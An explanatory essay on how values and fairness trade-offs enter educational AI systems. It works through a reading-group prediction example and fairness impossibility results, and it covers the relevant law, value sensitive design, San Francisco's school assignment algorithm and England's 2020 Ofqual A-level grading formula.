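# Values embedded in educational AI systems and their alignment with ethics and law

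## How values enter educational AI, and the standards it is judged by

An educational AI system is software that scores, predicts, monitors, recommends or converses as part of teaching, assessment or admission. The term covers plain statistical models as well as chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence and Education* (Holmes, Persson and colleagues, 2022), a review for the Council of Europe, dates the academic field to the 1980s. Schools and universities now use such software to mark essays, pick a pupil's next exercise, watch exam candidates through a webcam, warn staff about students who may drop out, and answer homework questions.

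An embedded value is a priority that a system's design, training or terms of use put into effect, whether or not anyone stated it. Some philosophers of technology reserve the term for values that designers intended and that the product serves when used properly. The wider sense suits education better because much of what matters in these systems got there unintentionally. Greenstein, Papapetrou and Mochaourab write in *Embedding Human Values into Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that digital technologies are value-laden "whether we like it or not".

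A primary school might use software to place seven-year-olds in reading groups. In September, each child takes a ten-minute test on a tablet, and the software estimates the chance that the child will be reading below the expected level by June. Children whose estimated chance is above a cut-off go into a slower group. This process involves value judgments, even though it looks like an administrative convenience. Someone chose to predict the child's reading level in June rather than whether the child likes books, to treat ten minutes on a tablet as a measure of reading, and to set the cut-off at a particular point. The company that sells the tool (the provider) made some of these choices, and the school (the deployer) made others, possibly without noticing.

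### Where the choices are

The largest choice is usually the target, the quantity that developers build a system to predict or maximise. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, give the example of a model that ranks college applicants by predicted success. Success might mean high grades, a degree, or service to the community, depending partly on the college's purpose. Grade average is a common choice, but it is a narrow measure of success. Biased graders and unequal access to learning resources also lower some groups' averages, and a model trained on those averages learns the pattern as though it were a fact about the students.

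A school can choose a sensible target and still measure it badly. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people care about, and many proxies used in education are weak. Eynon, in *Algorithmic bias and discrimination through digitalization in education*, points out that a correct answer is not the same as knowledge, and that downloading a file does not mean reading it. School records of dyslexia are flawed in a less obvious way, because diagnosis rates vary with family background. A model that uses these records is partly measuring whose parents obtained a diagnosis.

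Values also enter through the weight given to each kind of error. Suppose the reading tool puts a child's chance of struggling at p, and the school thinks that missing a struggling reader is r times as bad as sending a capable one to the slower group. Flagging the child is the better choice when p × r is greater than 1 − p, or equivalently when p is above 1/(1 + r). If a miss is four times as bad, the cut-off should be 20%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should be 50%, and if a miss is only a quarter as bad, 80%. A vendor that ships the tool with a 50% cut-off is therefore treating the two mistakes as equally bad, even if the manual calls it a default setting. People's ratios vary widely. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a study of tools that predict reoffending, cites estimates from 2.6 to more than 15 for how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.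 Those ratios would put the cut-off anywhere from 28% down to about 6%.

Educational AI systems pick up the habits of the people who produced their training data. Kizilcec and Lee describe a detector of students' emotions trained mostly on urban students; such detectors were more accurate for rural, suburban or urban students when the training sample came from the same kind of place. In another study they cite, dropout models trained on mostly male data were less accurate for women. Human raters matter just as much, since an essay scorer learns to reproduce their marks. Eynon cites research finding that some automated scorers favour white students. Checking a scorer against human marks helps, but it will not reveal biases that the scorer shares with the human raters.

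Nobody sets a chatbot a single outcome to predict, so values enter it differently. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) distinguish between an implicit route, where a system picks up values from patterns in data, and an explicit one, where developers write values down as rules or as a formula to maximise. A chatbot gets most of its values implicitly, from its training text and from people's ratings of its answers. The provider or the school can add values more explicitly through written instructions attached to every conversation. The resulting default behaviour amounts to a view about teaching, since giving a pupil who asks for help a finished solution reflects a different priority from giving a hint. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) reports little systematic study of which educational values language models embody.

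Values also enter through the contract between a school and its supplier, which is easy to overlook. As Williamson (2023) explains in *The Social life of AI in Education*, educational technology companies increasingly sell subscriptions instead of one-off software, and they can use the data pupils generate to develop new services that they also charge for. The contract therefore determines what data the company collects, what it may do with that data, and which features a school can refuse. Schools can sometimes change these terms. Education Week reported in 2026 that Microsoft had agreed to new student-privacy protections for AI. Deployers also add their own values when they use a product for something its makers did not plan. Eynon gives the example of a boredom detector that is meant to help a teacher adjust a lesson, but whose readings end up counting towards pupils' marks.

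### Counting the mistakes

Disagreements about whether a system is fair are often about which mistakes to count. The table uses invented numbers for the reading tool and two groups of 1,000 pupils. The base rate, the share of a group that will actually struggle, is 40% in group A and 25% in group B. For simplicity, the tool gives each pupil either a 70% or a 10% chance of struggling, and the school flags everyone who gets 70%.

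| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will struggle by June | 400 | 250 |
| Flagged | 500 | 250 |
| Flagged, but would have read well | 150 | 75 |
| Not flagged, but will struggle | 50 | 75 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 30% (150 of 500) | 30% (75 of 250) |
| False positive rate | 25% (150 of 600) | 10% (75 of 750) |
| Miss rate | 12.5% (50 of 400) | 30% (75 of 250) |

The false positive rate is the share of capable readers whom the tool wrongly flags. People often confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong, which in group A counts the same 150 children but divides by everyone flagged instead of by all capable readers. A score is calibrated if it matches how often children go on to struggle, so that about 70% of those given a 70% chance do. This tool is perfectly calibrated in both groups because, in each, 70% of flagged children and 10% of the others go on to struggle.

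Yet a capable reader in group A is two and a half times as likely to land in the slower group as a capable reader in group B. No programmer slipped up. If the scores are calibrated, they have to average out to the base rate within each group, so group A must receive more 70s than group B. More 70s bring more wrong flags, and in group A those fall on a smaller pool of capable readers. Chouldechova wrote the relation as a formula. With p for the base rate, w for the share of flags that are wrong and m for the miss rate:

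false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × w/(1 − w) × (1 − m)

If w and m are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the tool makes no wrong flags or no correct ones.

COMPAS is a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica showed that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a high-risk label as white defendants who did not. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and with rates that far apart, no imperfect tool could have met both standards.

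Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for scores of any kind. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups among people who have the trait, and equal average scores across groups among people who do not. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so a teacher who sorts children by eye is under the same constraint. Neither exception helps schools much, because base rates commonly differ and prediction is poor. Kizilcec and Lee describe a contest in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict teenagers' life outcomes from years of detailed surveys, and the best model explained about 20% of the variation in school grades.

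Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give a way to measure how severe the conflict is in practice. Their identity applies to any tool whose scores are calibrated over the whole population, even if they are not calibrated within each group. It adds the tool's miscalibration within groups to its imbalance in scores between groups, with suitable weights. The total always equals the tool's mean squared error (the average squared gap between the score and what happened) times the difference between group A's share of the people with the trait and its share of the people without it. For the tool in the table, the total is 0.135 × 0.171, or about 0.023, and all of it comes from unequal scores because the tool is perfectly calibrated. Halving the squared error would halve the total. An adjustment that doesn't change accuracy can only move unfairness from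 one kind to the other, and one that reduces accuracy increases the total. Unfairness in opposite directions cancels in this sum, so a small total does not guarantee that each part is small.

This fits the more relaxed view of some researchers. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests by Bell and colleagues on 18 real datasets, which suggested that the impossibility results often overstate the practical trade-off. If a tool is accurate and small violations are tolerable, it can roughly meet several criteria at once. But with a moderately accurate tool and base rates of 40% and 25%, the violations are not small, and someone has to choose which criteria to prioritize.

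Suppose the school insists on equal errors and finds a tool with a false positive rate of 20% and a miss rate of 20% in both groups. Then 27% of the flags in group A are wrong, compared with 43% in group B. A teacher who knows this has reason to take a group B flag less seriously, which would reintroduce different treatment by group. Requiring equal flag rates does not solve the problem. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites proofs that, when base rates differ, equal flag rates conflict with both calibration and equal error rates. Equal reliability is also a weak guarantee by itself. Kizilcec and Lee imagine a course where 25% of men and 50% of women will drop out. A tool could flag every man and a few poorly chosen women, be right a quarter of the time for each sex, and still meet the equal reliability standard.

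The choice should depend on what the flag does to the child. If flagged children are put in the slower group, false flags cause the harm and group A has the complaint. If they get a personal tutor instead, misses cause the harm and group B has the complaint, because the tool overlooks 30% of its struggling readers against 12.5% in group A. The figures in the table are the same in both cases. Beliefs about the base rates matter too. Someone who thinks the September test reflects real differences in reading will want similar scores to lead to similar treatment. Someone who thinks the groups are equally able, and that the test reflects which children have books at home, will want equal results across groups. Statistics can show the drawbacks of each choice, but they can't settle which of these people is right.

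### Ethical standards

Fairness in education had two meanings, equality and equity, long before it was measured with statistics such as false positive rates. Kizilcec and Lee illustrate them with an innovation, such as a maths tutor, that helps everyone. If it raises the results of an advantaged and a disadvantaged group by the same amount, its effect is equal and the gap between them stays the same. If it raises the disadvantaged group's results more, its effect is equitable and the gap narrows. In most of the educational technology studies they cite, the advantaged group gained more.

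The other standards are harder to quantify. Learners should become able to set goals, make choices and think without help, but a system can raise their marks while undermining these abilities. Their privacy matters because schools observe them closely for years and pupils can seldom opt out. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in actions that concern children, so a tool cannot be judged only by what it saves the school. Teachers also know things about a pupil that no dataset holds. In *Bidirectional Human–AI Alignment in Education for Trustworthy Learning Environments*, Shen (2025) argues for keeping grading, placement and discipline under human review, both to draw on this knowledge and to ensure that a person is accountable for the decisions.

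Few people would reject any item on this list. The trouble is that the items pull against each other:

- Nobody can fill in a table like the one above without recording which group each child belongs to, so checking for fairness costs some privacy. Leaving the information out doesn't make a model blind to it either, because other features can reveal it.
- A teacher's judgement can correct a bad prediction, or it can let prejudice back in. Kizilcec and Lee describe an admissions officer who distrusts the software and overrules it only when a prediction clashes with her stereotypes.
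- A pupil who asks for the answer is making a choice, and it may not be in the pupil's interest to get it. How far a tutor should respect the choice presumably depends on whether the pupil is seven or seventeen.

Eynon has a more basic objection to the fairness measures. They test only whether sorting errors fall evenly across groups, when the first question is whether anyone should sort seven-year-olds by predicted failure at all. She wants pupils, teachers and the public to have a say in that, including the option of not using the system. The objection is a good one, but the measures are still needed, because a school that sorts children, with or without software, makes errors at some rate for each group.

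### Legal standards

Discrimination law in Europe covers direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability. It also covers indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. The nearest American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. Kizilcec and Lee place most unfair algorithms under disparate impact, since nobody intended the result. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a rule of thumb in US employment law that treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the table, 50% of group A and 75% of group B stay out of the slower reading group. The ratio is 67%, so the perfectly calibrated tool would fail that test if regulators applied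 it to reading groups.

Data protection law governs personal information. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article usually does not apply when a teacher makes the real decision. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a score can itself count as the decision if the recipient relies heavily on it.

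The United States has no single equivalent. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) bars schools that receive federal education money from disclosing personal information in student records without consent, unless an exception applies (ACLU, 2025). One exception lets a school treat a software vendor as a "school official". Clarke (2026) wants Congress to hold these vendors to the same duties as schools and bar them from training commercial AI models on student data.

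The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies directly to companies, requiring online services to get parents' consent before they collect personal information from children under 13. An amended version of its rule has been in full effect since 22 April 2026 (Dupree and Bates, 2026, *COPPA’s Amended Rule Is Now in Full Effect*). Whether a school can consent in the parents' place is still covered by guidance rather than by the rule. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the rule, proposed adding school consent to it but held back to avoid a conflict with expected changes to the FERPA regulations, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025).

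Procedural fairness concerns how an institution reaches a decision, including whether the student gets notice, reasons and a chance to contest it. A college that admitted applicants by random number would not discriminate against any group, as Kizilcec and Lee observe, but the process would still be arbitrary and unaccountable. The European Convention on Human Rights and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child both protect the right to education. This right raises a broader question, which Holmes and colleagues ask, of whether schools may compel children to use an AI system at all. The EU's AI Act adds specific duties for some educational uses.

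### Why lawful and ethical are different tests

A legal question concerns a particular party, duty and place. FERPA, for example, binds the school, so a vendor can do things that greatly trouble parents without breaching it. Enforcement also matters. Williamson reports that schools often bear the burden of compliance, while companies go unaffected even when they fail to comply with data protection law. And the law hardly addresses much of what makes a tool good or bad for children. A reading program that raises test scores but leaves pupils disliking books may well comply with every statute mentioned here.

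A well-intentioned use of AI can also be unlawful. A teacher who pastes a struggling pupil's file into a consumer chatbot, hoping to find better ways to help, may be party to an unlawful disclosure. Similarly, a school might want to equalise the unequal false positive rates in the table. According to Kizilcec and Lee, that typically requires a different cut-off for each group. If the groups are racial, the school would be treating two children with the same score differently because of their race, and a court could well call that disparate treatment. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues for building AI systems to follow legal rules and principles, as a complement to other ways of making AI ethical. The school would need to answer both the legal and the ethical question about using two cut-offs, and the answers might conflict.

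## Ways of finding out whose interests a system serves

Before a school can judge its reading tool by ethical or legal standards, it has to know whom the tool affects and what each of them stands to gain or lose. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning describe a method for working this out. They define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, and they focus mainly on values with moral weight, such as privacy and fairness. The method is meant for designers at the start of a project, but it also works on systems already in use. It consists of three inquiries, which a team repeats, revising each in light of the others.

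The conceptual inquiry happens largely on paper. The team lists the direct stakeholders, who use the system or its output, and the indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. For each group, the team writes down the likely benefits and harms, names the value behind each one, and looks for values that conflict. Almost anyone can count as an indirect stakeholder, so Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to people the system affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat. Children may need an advocate. The team also has to define each value precisely enough to check it. In a project on cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors, researchers broke informed consent down into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement.

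In the empirical inquiry, the team interviews, surveys and observes the people concerned, and compares what they say with what they do. In the technical inquiry, the team examines which values each feature of the software supports or blocks. Blurring the picture in an office video link, for example, favours privacy but makes colleagues less aware of one another. In the cookie project's technical inquiry, the researchers found that browsers in 1999 still accepted every cookie by default, as they had in 1995. After building and testing new controls, they concluded that people who face too many requests for consent start to answer by rote, so they added "minimal distraction" to their definition of informed consent.

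### The reading tool, worked through

Suppose a school district buys the reading tool for all its primary schools. A first conceptual pass might look like this:

| | Could gain | Could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | Teaching at the right level | A year in the wrong group after one bad morning |
| Parents | An early warning | A say in the placement, and control over their child's data |
| Teachers | Groups ready in the first week | Room for their own judgement, if the list is hard to overrule |
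| District | Comparable figures for every school | Money and trust, if the placements prove wrong |
| Vendor | A renewed contract, and data for new products | Sales, if the predictions look poor |

Pupils and teachers are direct stakeholders, while parents are indirect ones unless the school shows them the score. A teacher with a child in the district belongs to two groups, teachers and parents.

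The first conflict is over the cut-off. Parents of capable readers want few false alarms and parents of struggling readers want few misses, though in September many parents won't know which kind of reader their child is. If the slower group gets an extra teacher, the district also has a financial reason to raise the cut-off so that fewer children qualify.

A less obvious conflict arises because the vendor wants its predictions to come true. If the slower group is taught well and most of the flagged children reach the expected level by June, those flags will count as mistakes, whereas if the group holds capable children back, more of the flags will turn out to be "right". A district that chose its vendor on accuracy alone could therefore reward the tool for harm done in the classroom.

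For the empirical inquiry, researchers could observe classrooms and count how many children change groups after September, because teachers may sincerely say that the list is only a starting point even when the groups stay the same until summer. They could also interview pupils, since seven-year-olds can usually say which group is the slow one, whatever the school calls it.

The technical inquiry would look at features such as the results screen. Showing a percentage instead of a red label lets the teacher distinguish a 55% chance of struggling from a 95% chance. A button for overruling the tool supports the teacher's judgement, unless the teacher has to write a justification each time. Keeping every child's answers after the school year ends helps the vendor develop products but reduces privacy. If the classroom visits showed that nobody ever moves up, the team could add "a chance to move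 up" to its list of values and build in a second test in November.

Friedman and colleagues advise treating most value conflicts as constraints on the design rather than as either/or choices. The November test is a good example because it makes both kinds of mistake less harmful. When no design can remove a conflict, they recommend that the stakeholders discuss it. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) criticises ethics courses built on similar lines for offering no clear way to settle competing claims or deal with unequal power. The same criticism applies here, since the district, unlike the pupils, can cancel the contract.

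### A real case in San Francisco

Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, used value sensitive design to find out why San Francisco's system for assigning children to public schools had failed. From 2011, families ranked the schools they wanted and a matching algorithm allocated the places. Siblings of current pupils had first priority, followed by children from the areas whose schools had the lowest test scores. According to its policy documents, the district mainly aimed to reduce racial isolation, widen access to opportunities and be transparent. In 2018 the school board found that segregation had increased and voted to replace the system.

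The researchers analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017. Among children with the neighbourhood priority, 96% got their first choice, compared with 58% of the others, so the priority worked in a narrow sense. But on average these children enrolled in schools where 45% of third-graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57% for the other children. Interviews with 13 parents suggested some reasons. One parent without a car said a counsellor had suggested a school three blocks uphill for a kindergartner with special needs. Another compared touring schools to a full-time job. None of the parents felt they clearly understood the algorithm.

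The interviews included few of the families the priority was supposed to help. Of the 12 parents who gave details about themselves, one reported a low income and none was Black. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The reasons for those families' choices therefore have to be partly inferred.

### Who gets to answer

The results of a stakeholder exercise depend heavily on who takes part. In *AIED ethics, a managerial perspective*, Hoareau, Amer-Yahia and Dessus (2024) applied value sensitive design to seven French educational platforms from the managers' perspective. One was a classroom with sensors that record gestures and posture, and another assessed medical students. The managers answered an open-ended survey and discussed the results at a joint meeting. They then did an exercise to identify direct and indirect users, possible value conflicts, and the balance of risks and benefits.

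Most of the managers were computer science researchers. Two of the platforms also had researchers as direct users, so one person could run a platform, study it and use it. Hoareau and colleagues point out that value sensitive design expects different stakeholders to bring different values, and they ask what happens when those values conflict within one person. They suggest that, in the worst case, one perspective would crowd out the others. The managers raised sensible concerns, including how to measure engagement reliably, how to prevent misuse of data, and the risk of surveillance, but the study did not ask students whether they shared them.

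Only two of the seven platforms in the study used AI, and teachers had not yet tried the AI feature on one of them. When the paper appeared, the second phase, which would follow selected projects to see how values became design decisions, had not begun. The findings therefore concern who spoke for the platforms' values and leave open whose values ended up in the software. A later study of students, *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (2026), examines how they prioritise ethical values when software monitors them and intervenes in their learning. *An emancipatory vision for designing (generative) AI for learner flourishing* (2026) cites a participatory version of value sensitive design for learning analytics and AI, published in 2025.

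In an earlier survey that also drew on insiders, *Ethics of AI in Education*, Holmes, Porayska-Pomsta and colleagues (2021) invited 60 leading researchers in the field to answer ten open questions about ethics, and 17 did. Only one flatly disagreed that the field pays too little attention to ethics, and that answer dealt only with the approval of research projects. When asked for the most important issues, nine mentioned data concerns such as ownership and privacy. Few mentioned the choice of teaching method, although the software applies one. One respondent, Vincent Aleven, said that "very few of us are trained in ethics!" Another, Ben du Boulay, noted that nobody needs ethical approval to deploy such a system in ordinary teaching.

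The survey had a response rate of 28%, so it probably over-represents researchers who already care about ethics. Seven of the respondents also helped write the paper. If even this group said little about teaching methods, the rest of the field may well have thought about them less.

Holmes and colleagues used the answers to draw up what they call a "strawman" framework of three overlapping circles: the ethics of data, of computation and of education. For the reading tool, the first circle would cover consent to collecting children's answers, the second the choice of cut-off, and the third whether to group children by ability at all. The overlap between computation and education is the least developed of the pairings. A question mark in the centre stands for problems nobody has identified yet. People can use the framework to notice what they have left out, but not to decide which concern should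 take priority.

### Fair errors and unjust purposes

In *Beyond "Fairness"*, Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021) share Eynon's view that fairness measures do not address whether to use a system at all. They trace the problem to structural injustice, the disadvantage that institutions reproduce through ordinary routines, often without anyone intending it. American schools have long funded, tested and disciplined groups of children unequally. Educational software is trained on the resulting records and incorporates the schools' ideas of normal behaviour. Making its errors equal across groups does not change the records or those ideas.

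Exam-monitoring software could be equally accurate across racial groups and still flag a disabled student's movements as suspicious. Emotion detectors are built on the assumption that some feelings are right for learning and that software should steer students towards them. A dropout predictor may be accurate and still lead teachers to expect less of the students it labels. Madaio and colleagues object in particular to Kizilcec and Lee's starting assumption that an innovation is "beneficial in general", because it leaves only the distribution of the benefits to discuss.

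They also doubt that consultation is enough. They warn of "participation-washing", where designers invite people to approve decisions already made. They want members of affected communities to be equal partners in a project, with the power to stop it.

Holmes and colleagues reply that failing to innovate has an ethical downside too. Teachers working without the tool also overlook struggling readers. The strength of this reply depends on evidence that the tool helps, which its supporters would have to provide. Barnes, Danish and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Ethical and Just AI in Education Research*, take a middle position. They agree with Madaio and colleagues that reproducing the status quo is unjust, but they still recommend measuring bias, ensuring that datasets include oppressed groups, and letting people intervene in a system's decisions.

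The middle position seems right, partly because the structural critique itself depends on comparisons between groups. One such comparison, the gap between 45% and 57% in San Francisco, is the best evidence that the priority system fell short. Madaio and colleagues allow that such comparisons "may be a good start". Their chapter uses theory and earlier research to examine types of software, so it gives a school good reasons to question its reading groups but can't show whether those particular groups do harm.

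Raffaghelli, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situated AI Ethics* that universal lists of principles ignore the conditions in which teachers make decisions. They propose looking at five levels: the individual, the classroom, the state, cultural norms and global pressures. They used policy documents, news reports and research to compare Australia, Finland, England, France, Italy, New Zealand and South Korea. Finnish teachers had a lot of freedom but unclear rules, while Italian schools had legal duties they lacked the capacity to meet. Across the seven countries, teachers often had to act as moral gatekeepers for AI without adequate support. This matters for the reading tool because a promise that teachers can always overrule it means little if they have no time to do so.

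The authors say their model has not been rigorously validated, and they were themselves the experts who checked the country comparisons. Their disagreement with universal ethics is narrower than it appears. They want teachers to stay attentive to universal principles, while Friedman and colleagues, who hold that some values are universal, accept that practice varies. Inuit families living in an igloo, for example, protect privacy through conventions rather than separate rooms. Local agreement can't settle every question, because a town might be content with reading groups that fail its poorest children.

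### What each kind of evidence can show

The San Francisco researchers learned different things from interviews, policy documents and application records. A fourth source is the output test, in which researchers change one detail of the input, such as a pupil's gender, and compare the results. With a chatbot, they can also offer pairs of options and record which it chooses.

| | Can reveal | Misses | Who can usually use it |
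|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Burdens and priorities that no database records | People who don't take part, and patterns no individual can see | Schools, vendors and researchers who can recruit people |
| Document requests | Official aims, contract terms, known problems | Everyday practice, and anything unwritten or withheld | Anyone, where a public records law covers the school |
| Outcome data | Differences between groups in what happened | Reasons, and what would have happened without the system | The district and often the vendor; others need permission or published data |
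| Output tests | Whether a given detail changes the result | What the school does with the result, and whether the target is sensible | Anyone, for a public chatbot; the school or vendor, for a closed tool |

An output test might show that the reading tool gives the same score to identical answers from a boy and a girl, but it wouldn't show whether the slower group helps anyone. To find out, the district could compare the June results of children just above and just below the cut-off, if the school applies it strictly. Those children were nearly alike in September, so a large gap in June would probably come from the placement. A parent who sees only one child's result can't make that comparison, and neither can a teacher with a single class.

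*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats this imbalance as part of the alignment problem. It borrows from economics the idea of a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. An AI system can go wrong because its objective is poor, because the people relying on it can't see what it does, or because it serves some principals at the expense of others. In LaCroix's example of predictive policing, the communities most affected are least able to correct the system. In schools, the vendor usually knows most about the model and has the least commercial reason to publish bad results. Some laws try to make organizations examine whose interests a system serves. The EU's AI Act, for example, provides for impact assessments by certain deployers. Otherwise, outsiders often depend on luck, as when the San Francisco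 researchers got their application data from a public records request that a local journalist had made for a story about parents gaming the system.

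## England's exam-grading algorithm of 2020

Outsiders seldom get to see how a system that grades students works, but England's exam regulator, Ofqual, published the formula for its 2020 grading algorithm, its own tests of the formula and eventually the computer code. The formula determined A-level grades, which run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. Students usually take A-levels in three subjects at 18, two years after their GCSE exams. Universities make offers that depend on the A-level results, so a student can lose a place over a single grade.

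On 18 March 2020 the education secretary cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. A formal direction on 31 March required Ofqual to ensure, "as far as is possible", that standards held and that the spread of grades resembled that of earlier years. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), published on A-level results day, explains the method it used.

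Ministers made the largest value judgement in their instructions, before anyone had written a formula. Ofqual's first stated aim was to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved in the exams. Ministers also required those grades to produce roughly the usual national totals. A method could meet both requirements only if it was good at identifying which students should get which grades.

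### What the teachers sent in

Ofqual asked schools for the grade that each student would most likely have got in each subject, and for the student's place in a rank order. It wanted the ranking because teachers are better at ordering students than at predicting grades. According to the research that Ofqual reviewed, about half of teachers' predicted grades are right, a third are too high and a sixth are too low. Predicted and actual grades still correlate at between 0.76 and 0.85, which is possible because a teacher can get every grade wrong and still rank the class correctly.

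The grades submitted in June were optimistic. They would have raised the share of A-levels at A or above from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%, whereas the previous year's change had been about one percentage point. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Each prediction may have been reasonable, but some students have a bad day in a real exam season.

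Ofqual chose to put more weight on the statistics rather than start from the teachers' grades and change them only where there was statistical evidence against them. In its consultation, 54% of responses agreed with this approach. In A-level classes of ordinary size, the calculated result then depended on the teachers' rankings of students but not on the grades they had given.

### From a school's past results to a student's grade

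The calculation ran separately for each subject in each school. For A-levels, it began with the school's results in that subject over the previous three years. Exam boards then adjusted those results according to whether this year's students had done better or worse in their GCSEs than the earlier ones. For each grade, the formula was:

P = (1 − r)C + r(C + q − p)

- P is the predicted share of this year's students who will get that grade or better.
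- C is the share of the school's past students who got that grade or better.
- q is the share of this year's students who would get it if students with their GCSE results did as well as such students do nationally.
- p is the same national prediction for the school's past students.
- r is the share of students whose GCSE results are on record, taking this year's share or the past share, whichever is lower.

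To calculate p and q, Ofqual divided students into ten bands by average GCSE score and looked up how each band had done nationally. In Ofqual's example subject, 36.1% of students in the top band got an A*, compared with 0.5% in the fifth band.

The formula simplifies to P = C + r(q − p). Suppose 10% of a school's past students got an A or better in history (C), the national predictions are 15% for this year's class (q) and 12% for past classes (p), and 80% of students have GCSE records (r). Then P = 10% + 0.8 × (15% − 12%) = 12.4%. In a class of 30, that is 3.7 students, which rounds to four, so the four students the teachers ranked highest get an A or better.

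Exam boards then adjusted the national totals. They turned each student's position into an invented mark, with 100 marks to a grade, and pooled the marks for the whole country. They then moved the grade boundaries to fit the national prediction for the subject, which mostly affected students close to a boundary. Senior examiners normally look at students' scripts before they settle the boundaries, but there were no scripts in 2020.

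The formula made no allowance for improvements in a school's teaching, although q would reflect a stronger intake. Ofqual's reason was that schools rarely sustain improvement. In an earlier analysis of GCSE results, only 0.8% of schools had exceeded the national change two years in a row. That is a good argument about schools in general, but the formula could still disadvantage a student whose school had just replaced a weak physics department.

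### A strong student at a school without top grades

If nobody at a school has got an A* in chemistry for three years, C is zero. If the past students were all in the fifth GCSE band, and this year's class has 29 students in that band and one in the top band, Ofqual's example figures make p 0.5% and q (29 × 0.5% + 36.1%)/30, or about 1.7%. If everyone's GCSE results are on record, P is about 1.2%, which is 0.36 of a student in a class of 30. That rounds to zero, so even the school's best chemist gets at most an A unless the national adjustment lowers the boundary far enough.

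Her grade would be the same even if her teachers were certain that she would get an A*. The formula's only direct evidence of her ability was her GCSE band, and even the top band counted for only about a third of an A*. With two such students in the class, P would be about 2.4%, or 0.7 of a student, and they would get one A* between them.

Ofqual knew about this problem. According to its *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* (2020), the most notable interest before results day was in students whose ability might be unusual for their school. In *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020), Ofqual concluded that an appeals process after the results was essential for students whom the model might misjudge. Under Ofqual's *Extraordinary regulatory framework, General Qualifications COVID-19* (2020), schools would appeal on a student's behalf, and one ground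 was that the calculation had used the wrong data. The policy changed before the process came into use, so nobody knows how many of these students it would have helped.

The same arithmetic applied at the bottom of the scale. If a school's past results implied one fail, the student ranked last got it. Noden, Rutherford and colleagues (2021), in *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, counted 20,260 A-level entries for which teachers had proposed an E, the lowest pass. On results day, 28% of these entries received a fail.

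### Small classes

A formula based on percentages makes little sense for a class of three, and Ofqual decided that teachers' grades should stand where the numbers were very small. It measured class size using the harmonic mean of the 2020 entry and the total past entry, a type of average that is closer to the smaller number. Below 5, students got their teachers' grades. Above 15, the formula alone decided the distribution of grades. Between 5 and 15, teachers' grades and the formula were combined on a sliding scale. A class of 8 with 24 past students has a harmonic mean of 12, so the teachers' grades counted for 30% and the formula for 70%.

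Because teachers' grades were generous on average, small classes did well. The table uses Ofqual's figures for seven A-level subjects.

| Subject | Schools small enough to keep their teachers' grades | Results at A or above, compared with the national prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Latin | 72% | +19.7 points |
| German | 70% | +15.8 points |
| Music | 69% | +17.5 points |
| French | 51% | +10.1 points |
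| History | 11% | +1.3 points |
| Maths | 9% | +0.4 points |
| Psychology | 8% | +0.5 points |

The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points at fee-paying schools, to 48.6%. It rose by 2.0 points at comprehensives, which take pupils of all abilities, and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual noted that changes in results also differ between types of school in ordinary years. Still, small classes probably explain much of the gap, since colleges tend to teach popular subjects to big groups. The advantage was concentrated in the top grades, and comprehensives gained slightly more than fee-paying schools at grade C or above.

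Ofqual had expected small classes to push up national results. It could have offset this by lowering grades in larger classes, but it decided that students in those classes should not be penalised for other schools' generous grading. That choice was defensible. It left students in larger classes worse off only relative to those in small classes, but this disadvantage matters when students compete for university places.

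### How many grades were wrong

The calculated grade was lower than the teachers' grade for 39.1% of A-level entries (about 281,000), the same for 58.7% and higher for 2.2%. Most reductions were by a single grade, but they added up for students taking several subjects. Noden and colleagues found that 68% of students had at least one grade below the one their teachers had submitted, and that 10.3% were three or more grades down in total.

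Many of the teachers' grades were too high, so a lowered grade was not necessarily wrong. Without exams, no one can say whether the teacher's grade or the algorithm's was closer to what a particular student would have earned. The best available evidence is a test Ofqual ran beforehand, in which it used data from earlier years to predict students' 2019 grades. The prediction was exactly right for 68% of grades in history, 65% in biology, 61% in maths, 50% in French and 42% in German.

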